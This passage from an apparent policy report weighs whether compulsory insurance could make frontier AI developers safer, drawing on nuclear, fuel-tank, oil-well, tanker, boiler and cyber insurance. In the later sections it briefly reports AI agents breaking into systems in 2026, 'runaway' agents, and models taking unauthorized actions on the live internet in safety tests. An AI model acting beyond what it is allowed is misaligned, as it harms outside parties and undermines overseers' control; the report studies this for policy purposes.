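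Operators have a much stronger reason to protect their own plants, because a serious accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for cleanup. Operators buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that they own and the only company that sells it to them. According to the rating agency AM Best, the mutual can charge its members ten times their annual premium after a large loss but has never done so, and its nuclear engineers work on preventing losses. Unlike an operator that loses its reactor, an AI developer whose model caused a disaster might still have a working copy of the model.

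The Act's main test was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the other reactor owners owed nothing. The Act worked as a way to compensate people, but insurers had been covering reactors for two decades by then and had not prevented the accident.

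### Inspections and the price of a nuclear policy

A pool of insurance companies provides the first $500 million of cover. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes how the pool's engineers examine plants during design, construction and operation, recommend improvements and collect information for setting premiums. An engineering rating factor raises or lowers each plant's premium according to how well the operator runs the plant.

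The average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the policy limit, compared with the 6 to 10 percent that Trout expects insurers to charge for frontier AI catastrophes. With premiums this low, insurers can offer only small discounts for safety. If a good rating took 20 percent off, the operator would save $300,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in that much in seven and a half hours, so no operator would keep a reactor shut for an extra day to win the discount. The insurers' recommendations probably matter more than the discount, because a large reactor cannot legally operate without cover.

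The insurers also hold back part of the premiums and return it years later if the whole industry has had few claims. This gives operators another small shared interest in safety.

Despite decades of experience, private insurers offer a lower limit on nuclear cover, after inflation, than they did in the late 1950s. The first policies had a limit of $60 million, according to American Nuclear Insurers, or about $670 million in 2024 prices. The required amount rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Act, in the text on OpenJurist, ties the requirement for large reactors to the most that private insurers will offer, so a reluctance to buy does not explain the low limit. This gives reason to doubt that private cover for AI catastrophes will grow steadily as insurers learn about the risk.

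### The operators' own inspectorate

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare with other plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

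The operators had a good reason to police each other, because another bad accident anywhere in the country could have led the government to shut even well-run plants. Frontier developers may be in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them.

American reactors became much more reliable over the next two decades. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But the NRC also tightened its rules and increased its inspections after the accident. Every operator was subject to the regulator, the institute and the insurers at the same time, so no comparison group can show how much each contributed. The timing suggests that the regulator and the institute contributed more, because the insurers' inspections began long before the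 improvement did.

Greater reliability also made money for the operators, since they can't sell electricity from a reactor that has broken down. An AI developer that delays a release to avoid an unlikely harm to strangers gets no such reward.

### The limit on liability as a subsidy

American nuclear operators owe nothing for damage beyond about $16 billion. An accident could easily exceed that limit, as the one at Fukushima in Japan did in 2011. The plant's owner has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, roughly four times the American limit.

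Some economists count the liability limit as a subsidy, because without it operators would have to buy more cover or put more of their own assets at risk. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates vary so widely because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are, and valuing a limit for AI would pose the same problem.

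Copying the Price-Anderson Act could speed up the AI race. In the two-developer example, a developer that can pay $500 billion expects to pay an extra $20 billion in damages if it goes fast. If the law limited its liability to $16 billion, going fast would add only $0.64 billion to what it expects to pay. Compulsory insurance would then have made the developer's position much safer, as Congress intended for nuclear companies in 1957. A temporary limit might also become permanent. Congress first passed the Act for ten years and has extended it to the end of 2065.

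The last layer, in which Congress decides on further relief, could also weaken the incentive to be careful. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting the government to pay "charity hazard." Tran (2026) draws on nuclear liability among other models for AI in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, and questions whether governments should back private AI risks with public money at all, since the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or clean energy.

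### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks provide stronger evidence that premiums can change behavior. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring tank owners, most of whom ran gas stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public insurance funds. These charged a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank per year, so the owner of a 30-year-old tank paid the same as the owner of a new one.

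By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared what happened next in the three states.

Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and the insurer added 10 to 20 percent after a leak. Some insurers refused to cover the oldest bare steel tanks.

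Between 1990–94 and 1996–2003, the average share of sites with a new leak each year fell from 6.5 to 2.6 percent in Michigan, from 5.2 to 2.8 percent in Illinois and from 3.6 to 1.8 percent in Indiana. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's initial rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra decline prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

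About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open, where owners got rid of more of their old tanks. The rest came from closures. The share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but the sites that closed in Michigan had leaked more often. The premiums seem to have affected which sites closed, with little effect on how many.

Owners had a financial reason to respond. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year earlier saved about $3,300 in premiums, more than the roughly $2,700 it cost the owner, mostly in interest, to bring the expense forward.

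This is a good study, but only one state changed its policy. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Some owners may have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, although failing to report one could bring a penalty of $11,000 a day. Officials also required a leak inspection whenever an owner removed a tank.

A more serious limitation for AI is that Yin and colleagues compared risk-scaled insurance with cheap flat-rate insurance, not with having no insurance. A frontier developer that would have to pay for a catastrophe from its own assets is closer to the uninsured case. The Michigan result therefore supports scaling premiums to risk more than it supports making insurance compulsory.

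In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue for insurance over other policies. They say that fines after a leak do not work on small companies, which can escape them through bankruptcy, and that companies may ignore rules on how to manage the risk.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Texas provides better evidence on compulsion. Oil and gas producers are supposed to plug wells they no longer use, because an unplugged well can pollute groundwater. A small producer can avoid this expense by going out of business and leaving the state with an orphan well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to provide a bond or similar guarantee. If a producer fails to plug its wells, the company that issued the bond must pay. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of a bond depended on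 the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the law reduced pollution and pushed many small producers out of the industry. About 16 percent of producers left in the year the requirement took effect, compared with about 10 percent who would have left without it. Among the smallest fifth, 28 percent left that year, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth.

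Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual license, and the state had assigned renewal months long before. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already had a bond with similar producers that did not need one yet. Output from the smallest 80 percent of producers fell by about 5 percent when they had to get a bond. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, so total production fell by less.

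Departing producers left behind 65 percent fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are less certain because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual producers.

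The Texas results also look better because they involve bonds rather than insurance. A bond company that pays for a cleanup can try to recover the money from the producer. Because the producer still owes the full amount, a bond creates less moral hazard than an insurance policy.

The requirement has since become much less effective. Texas had about 18,000 orphan wells in 2002 and 9,372 in 2016, judging by figures from the industry association TIPRO (2023). The number has risen again to more than 11,000, according to *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The article calls this a record, although the 2002 figure was higher. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the cleanup cost at $202 million.

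One reason is that the bonds are too small. Texas set their size in the early 1990s, and they now fall far short of the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Utah has recently tried to avoid this problem by requiring larger bonds from producers with more wells at risk of becoming orphans, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

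A fixed requirement for AI developers could become outdated much faster. A $2 billion policy is a serious commitment for a start-up with $5 billion, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was eight times the policy limit. Lawmakers could tie the required cover to a developer's size or the capabilities of its models.

### Moving the danger to companies that cannot pay

Companies can respond to liability by giving dangerous work to someone else. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined hazards such as workplace chemicals that cause disease decades after exposure. A large company that hands the hazardous task to a small supplier protects its own assets, and the supplier may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. The study covered the American economy from 1967 to 1980 and linked tougher liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry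 of more small corporations in risky industries. Small companies can multiply for many reasons, so this suggests evasion but doesn't prove it.

More direct evidence comes from the oil industry. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that producers often sell wells that earn little, and that these wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells then produce about as much as similar unsold wells, but the buyers are less likely to plug them. The data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), so the pattern is not just a result of Texas's small bonds.

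This kind of evasion is harder in AI because only a rich company can train a frontier model. But a developer could pay a small contractor to run its most dangerous tests, or license a model to a start-up that operates the riskiest agents. The Price-Anderson Act deals with a similar problem by making the operator's insurance cover anyone who is liable for the accident, including suppliers. An AI law could likewise require the developer's policy to cover its contractors and licensees, which would give the insurer a reason to ask who they were.

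### Tanker spills and the Oil Pollution Act

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The Act made shipowners strictly liable for cleanup costs and damage, up to a limit based on the ship's size. The limit does not apply if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. Owners must prove that they can pay up to the limit, usually with a guarantee from an insurer. The Act also phased out single-hull tankers.

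The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's shipping refused to provide the guarantees, partly because victims would be able to sue them directly. New specialist companies offered guarantees before the deadline for tankers at the end of 1994, and oil kept arriving, although some people had predicted that tankers would stop serving American ports. An insurance requirement for AI might also attract new insurers after the established ones refused, but they would not have decades of accidents to study, as the companies that guaranteed tankers did.

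The Act may well have made shipowners more careful, but the figures on spills cannot show by how much. Tankers spilled about 5 million gallons in American waters in 1990 and well under half a million in each of the remaining years of the decade. But a single ship, the *Mega Borg*, caused most of the 1990 total, and the fall came before the requirement for guarantees took effect. Large tanker spills were also becoming rarer worldwide, from about 25 a year in the 1970s to 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s. Better navigation and international safety rules probably explain much of this decline, and the double hulls helped later.

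The Act's rules for offshore wells were much weaker. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, the limit on liability for damage other than cleanup costs was $75 million. BP did not rely on the limit, and the disaster eventually cost it more than $60 billion. The company had mostly insured itself, through a captive insurer, so no outside insurer had enough at stake to insist on a safer well. This is a good argument for Trout's proposal to bar frontier developers from using captives to meet an insurance requirement.

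### Boiler inspections

Supporters of insurance usually cite its historical success with steam boilers, which exploded frequently in the 19th century. In 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people, and the next year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors checked each boiler for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves before insuring it. For many years the company spent more on inspections than on claims.

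Factory owners bought boiler insurance voluntarily, because an explosion would wreck their own factories. The insurer's engineers learned from thousands of boilers which designs were likely to fail, and passed this on to manufacturers. States began to adopt strict boiler laws in the early 20th century, and mechanical engineers published a standard design code in 1915.

Explosions became rare, but nobody has good evidence of how much the insurance contributed. Steel improved over the same period, and careful owners may have been more likely to buy a policy. The history does show that an insurer can make inspection its main business when the warning signs are visible and customers have similar equipment.

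### How frontier AI compares

Four features recur in these industries, although not every industry had all of them.

| Industry | Could insurers measure the risk? | Were losses frequent? | Was there a specialist or mutual insurer? | Did the law require cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Yes, from age and materials | Yes | Several commercial insurers | Yes |
| Texas wells | Mostly | Yes | Bond companies | Yes |
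| Oil tankers | Mostly | Yes | Both | Yes |
| Boilers | Yes, by inspection | Yes | Specialist | Not at first |
| Nuclear power | Partly | No | Both | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Poorly so far | Not catastrophic ones | Only proposals | No |

Lawmakers could give frontier AI the last two features by requiring insurance and encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, but they cannot create the first two by law.

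Nuclear insurers also have few losses to learn from, but engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from how often its pumps, valves and backup generators fail. No one can break a frontier model down into parts with known failure rates. Near misses like the break-ins of July 2026 could be as informative to AI insurers as emergency shutdowns are to nuclear inspectors. But a developer may replace its best model within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades.

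The potential losses from AI are also much larger. Cleaning up a fuel leak cost an average of $125,000, and tank owners had to carry $1 million of cover, so the insurer usually bore almost the whole loss and had good reason to prevent it. A trillion-dollar AI catastrophe would far exceed any insurer's limit. Nuclear power is a better comparison in this respect, but the evidence for insurance is weakest in that industry.

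One comparison gives more support to insurance for AI. Trout argues that insurance adds the most when accidents hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers already punish companies for dangerous products. Fuel leaks often harmed neighbors who shared the groundwater, and the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly not be customers either.

The most important difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is that AI developers are racing each other. For most of the nuclear industry's history, American reactor operators sold electricity as local monopolies at prices that regulators set to cover their costs, so they could pass the cost of safety on to customers and share what they learned without helping a competitor. No operator expected to win most of the world's electricity market by moving faster than the others. Frontier developers might resist sharing inspection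 results with a mutual insurer if the results also revealed how close they were to a breakthrough.

Gas stations compete, but a station that replaces its tanks early can still be in business the next year. The owner of the three old tanks saved more in premiums than it cost to act sooner. In the two-developer race, $20 billion of risk-scaled cover makes caution $1.2 billion cheaper, 4 percent of the $30 billion a developer gains by going fast.

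In both Michigan and Texas, insurance mostly got rid of bad equipment and weak companies. A similar law for AI would put the most pressure on developers that could barely afford the cover. Driving some of them out could help a little, because fewer teams usually make a disaster less likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the leading companies are best able to pay, and they would still be racing one another.

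## Whether insurers can price and police frontier AI risk

Insurers of Michigan's fuel tanks could base premiums on a tank's age and materials, but insurers have no such simple measure for a frontier model. They faced a similar problem with hacking. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against hacking, expect insurance to do little for AI safety. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks it could do a lot with help from the law.

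### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of liability. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, and people whose data had leaked began to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 study in which the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses, more than it spent investigating the breach or notifying the victims. Insurers offered to cover these costs. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security hoped insurers would also make companies more secure, by learning from claims which precautions worked and giving discounts to companies that took them.

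In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this failed because insurers knew too little. Companies kept most attacks quiet, and attackers changed their methods so often that old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received far more claims than they expected for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to the paper.

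Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it required a second proof of identity at login while leaving some old accounts unprotected. A technical inspection might have found those accounts. But brokers and clients wanted light assessments, and an insurer that insisted on a thorough one could lose business to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

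Lawyers made the shortage of information worse. Insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack, and these lawyers sometimes do not want a record of which safeguards were in place, because victims could use it in court. If a written report would prevent $1 million of future claims but add $3 million to the damages from the present one, the insurer is better off without it, even though nobody then learns how to prevent the next attack.

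Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI. Companies have little reason to publicize their AI failures, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and most insurers lack the staff to examine a model. They make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and could become frequent enough to provide good data.

Their evidence about AI itself is thinner than their evidence about hacking. They cite a survey in which only 20 percent of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models, and another in which 97 percent of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls. The second figure could support the other side, since an insurer can check for access controls fairly easily and refuse to cover a company without them.

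### Wider doubts about insurers as regulators

The hope that insurers will act as regulators is older than AI insurance. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that government regulators generally have no advantage in gathering information and that nobody pays them for good results. But an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk.

Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz think supporters exaggerate how often policing by insurers makes anyone safer. In their view, insurers mostly undo some of the carelessness that their own cover creates. A deductible, for instance, leaves the policyholder with part of the loss, but without insurance the policyholder would have borne all of it.

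Competition also discourages insurers from preventing accidents, as Trout acknowledges in discussing Abraham and Schwarcz's work. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million making a client safer, cutting its expected claims from $10 million to $7 million a year. The insurer must charge $9 million that year to recover its costs, but a rival can charge the client $8 million and make a profit.

Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be effective, so their doubts apply more to ordinary insurers competing for AI business than to the single mutual insurer that Trout wants developers to form.

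### Trout's reply

The first step in Trout's framework is to ask how far companies' incentives are from what society would want, since insurers can only improve incentives that are already poor. The second is to ask whether insurers in that market have the means and motive to correct them. Trout concludes that the potential for a net regulatory effect, where insurers' pressure for safety outweighs moral hazard, is greatest for catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

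As support, Trout cites research finding that insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for catastrophic pollution made them more careful. But the studies of catastrophic pollution include the one on Michigan's fuel tanks, where leaks were common and fairly cheap to clean up, so that study is weak evidence about disasters that might cost a trillion dollars.

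Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) answers Schwarcz and Wolff. Every new risk lacks loss data at first, and AI is in one way easier to study than nuclear power was, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. Cyber insurers have also improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and agree on some precautions to require, such as software that watches each computer for signs of an attack.

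Trout accepts the criticism of lawyers and adds that some have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was hacked. The proposed remedy is mandatory disclosure combined with strict liability.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff, like Trout, want mandatory reporting, and Trout agrees with them that the market will not work well without government intervention. They still disagree about whether insurers would use better information to reward safety or keep basing premiums on revenue because that is cheaper.

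### How insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe

Trout tests insurers' judgment using their loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent. In 2017 the global NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, but the loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4 percent. By this measure insurers were charging too much, if anything. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to remote work during the pandemic making companies easier to attack. But Schwarcz and Wolff report that the surge in ransomware began in 2019, and if so, the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation.

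As Trout concedes, a good loss ratio also does not show that an insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful, with expected claims of $1 million each, and half are careless, with expected claims of $3 million each. If the insurer charges everyone $4 million, its loss ratio is on target at 50 percent, but no customer saves anything by being careful.

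Life insurers had models of epidemics and coped fairly well with the pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily, partly because courts rejected exclusions the insurers had relied on.

Insurers failed more clearly with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

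Insurers did better with nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accidents supported the insurers' figure. However, the premiums could also have been high because insurers knew very little about the risk and charged extra to be safe.

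Trout concludes that insurers price known uncertainties fairly well but fail on dangers that nobody had considered, which governments usually miss too. Terrorism doesn't fit this rule well. Trout notes that earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage without much reaction from American insurers, so they were neglecting a danger they knew about. Insurers could similarly know that an AI catastrophe is possible and still cover it at no extra charge until one happens.

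### What the cover might cost

Insurers' uncertainty about AI would probably affect the premiums they charge. Trout compares typical premiums as a share of the policy limit, and the last column of the table below applies these rates to $50 million of cover. Technology errors cover pays when a company's product or service fails and costs a customer money.

| Type of cover | Annual premium as a share of the limit | Price of $50 million of cover |
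|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05 to 0.5% | $25,000 to $250,000 |
| Technology errors | 0.3 to 3% | $150,000 to $1.5 million |
| Catastrophic AI risk | Over 10% (Trout's expectation) | Over $5 million |

An insurer that charges 10 percent of a policy's limit each year, and aims to pay out half its premiums in claims, is pricing as if it will lose the full limit about once every 20 years. It might believe that, or it might have added a large margin because it didn't know how likely a loss was.

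### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when one customer's loss does not make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payout will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Its average loss is the same, but it needs about 50 times as much in reserve.

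*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that dependence on a few underlying models is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI, and that most other obstacles are familiar problems in a new form. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to limit how much cover they sell and exclude the worst events, as they did in cyber insurance.

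Trout accepts that pooling risk works badly for catastrophes but argues that insurers with a lot of money at stake would work harder to prevent them. This argument is stronger for a few frontier developers, whom an insurer could inspect closely, than for the thousands of businesses that use their models.

Contracts could also shift the cost of a shared failure from the developer that caused it to its customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, according to CSIS. A customer that paid $200,000 in fees and lost $10 million would bear the other $9.8 million or claim it from its own insurer. The developer's premium would then reflect very little of the damage. Third parties haven't agreed to this limit, so their claims would still affect the premium.

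### Models that change within months

A yearly policy may outlast the model that the insurer examined. Schwarcz and Wolff have the better argument about past claims, because those claims will usually concern models that developers have already replaced. Trout proposes testing the current model instead.

Some of the data insurers need already exists. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests, or about 8 percent. An insurer could repeat such tests on every new model. It would need roughly 550 tests per model to reliably distinguish one that misbehaves in 8 percent of tests from one that misbehaves in 4 percent, which is far more practical than testing how reactors melt down.

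The insurer would then know how often a model misbehaved, but not how much damage it might do. Nobody has a reliable way to convert an 8 percent failure rate in tests into the chance of a $2 billion accident. Insurers may not even be able to run the tests. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted access to the newest models left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk." An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that withheld access, but that threat is weak while developers are free to go without insurance.

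### Misuse by other people

Criminals adapt to whatever safeguards an insurer requires, and they may leave no sign of which model they used. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if someone uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A victim who doesn't know whom to sue can't bring a claim against the developer, even under strict liability, so the developer's insurer has no loss to learn from.

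Trout largely concedes that insurers have more difficulty with deliberate harm. Insurance can attract crime, because kidnappers may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay the ransom. CSIS reports a similar argument from Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. This problem is smaller for a developer's liability policy, which would pay the victims of an attack rather than the attacker.

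### Insurers' AI exclusions

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never considered when setting the price. They call this exposure "silent AI". In July 2026 Trout's employer and its co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, estimated that over 90% of insurers' potential losses from AI agents were silent. Insurers that covered terrorism for free in 2000 were in a similar position.

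Many insurers are now securing the right to exclude AI. Standard AI exclusion forms from Verisk's policy-writing unit became available in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions, mostly using these forms, and state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could then lose cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

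Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. For example, if a warehouse uses AI to write its safety manual and a forklift later injures a worker, lawyers could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of AI.

Insurers that have the right to exclude AI do not always do so. AIG obtained approval for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. CSIS also cites a table of 14 AI risks and 8 types of business insurance that shows about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. This figure overstates how far insurers have retreated, because it counts combinations that nobody would expect to be covered, such as a patent dispute under employment insurance.

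Insurers have reasons for their caution. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether private companies can insure a risk. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three outright, including those for the largest possible loss and for whether insurers know enough about their customers. AI-related losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, so insurers have no typical claim on which to base a price.

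More than 90 percent of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in the Geneva Association's survey wanted cover for generative AI. Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies, and expected a separate AI insurance market to develop as the cyber insurance market had. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and Schwarcz and Wolff complain that it did so without making customers much safer.

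### Specialist insurers and the developers' own cover

A few companies already sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised since 2018. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for mistakes by AI systems, and Trout's employer offers up to $50 million for AI agents. That insurer requires customers to meet a safety standard and pass outside tests every quarter. These requirements are much closer to what Trout hopes for than to the questionnaires that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor raised only $10 million, so it could not safely back much cover by itself.

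These products are mainly for companies that build applications or use AI. Even the $50 million limit is one-fortieth of the $2 billion that Trout would require frontier developers to hold.

CSIS reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. At the risk-based rates in the two-developer example, this policy would add $18 million to the cost of moving fast, compared with a $30 billion gain. Trout expects existing policies to exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so this one may not cover the worst accidents. CSIS also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds, and that both companies have considered captive insurers.

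### Insurers' response to the 2026 incidents

The break-ins by AI agents in July and August 2026 could have led insurers to demand better containment, but CSIS finds that the market mainly reacted by excluding more from coverage. Its leading example is Verisk's work on new exclusions for AI agents. However, Verisk confirmed this work on July 10, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in therefore did not prompt Verisk to start writing the exclusions, though it may have encouraged insurers to adopt them.

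Cyber insurers have also begun adapting their policies to AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). One uncertainty is who counts as a "user". If a policy defines users as employees and contractors, it may not cover damage caused by a company's own runaway agent.

Standard cybersecurity controls may not be enough for AI risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that these controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. The article is based on an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk and so benefits if insurers believe they need it. If the figure is even roughly right, insurers cannot simply reuse the list of precautions that Trout cites as a success of cyber insurance.

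### Whether refusal slows anyone down

CSIS warns that in the worst case a lack of insurance could bring the spread of AI to a "screeching halt". Trout reports a similar effect after September 11, 2001, when major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped because terrorism cover had become unavailable or too expensive and banks often required it as a condition of their loans.

No law requires frontier developers to carry insurance, and the largest can pay most claims themselves. If insurers refuse to cover a rich developer, it has no less incentive to avoid harm, since it still has to pay for the harm it causes, but nobody outside the company gains the right to inspect it. An uninsured start-up with $5 billion is more worrying, because it can race at the risk of a $100 billion accident and could pay victims at most 5 percent of their losses.

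Insurers' refusal to cover businesses' use of AI could still slow developers indirectly, because some businesses would use less AI and the prize for winning the race would shrink. In the two-developer example, a 10 percent smaller prize lowers the gain from speed from $30 billion to $27 billion. Where victims can collect up to $500 billion, speed adds $20 billion to a developer's expected damages, so the prize would have to shrink by about a third before both developers slowed down. Careful developers would lose customers along with reckless ones.

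Insurers could give developers a commercial reason to seek certification by covering only businesses that use certified models. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that insurers' nervousness about hacking in the 2010s helped make better login security standard. But an insurer covering a bank's chatbot mostly cares whether it will give customers wrong answers, and a model that answers customers correctly could still be dangerous in its developer's own laboratory.

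In China, by contrast, four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 for expanding insurance in priority technologies, including AI. A state-controlled insurer already covers some copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content. If American insurers withdrew from AI coverage while Chinese insurers expanded it, American developers could lose business customers at home while their Chinese rivals gained customers.

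## What AI laws, bills and lawsuits provide so far

No AI safety law enacted so far in the United States or the European Union makes an executive personally liable, and none requires a frontier developer to hold insurance. The laws mainly make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the company pays any fine. Several proposals go much further, including two bills in Congress that would allow prison sentences. The proposals differ in whom they can punish, whether anyone has to be harmed first, and what role insurers could play.

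### Proposals that reach individuals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would reserve the heaviest liability for AI systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. Developers of these systems would face strict liability and in some cases personal criminal liability under his plan, which appears in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. To qualify for a safe harbor, where it would be liable only if at fault, a developer would have to show that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a personal assistant might be autonomous and general but too weak to do much damage.

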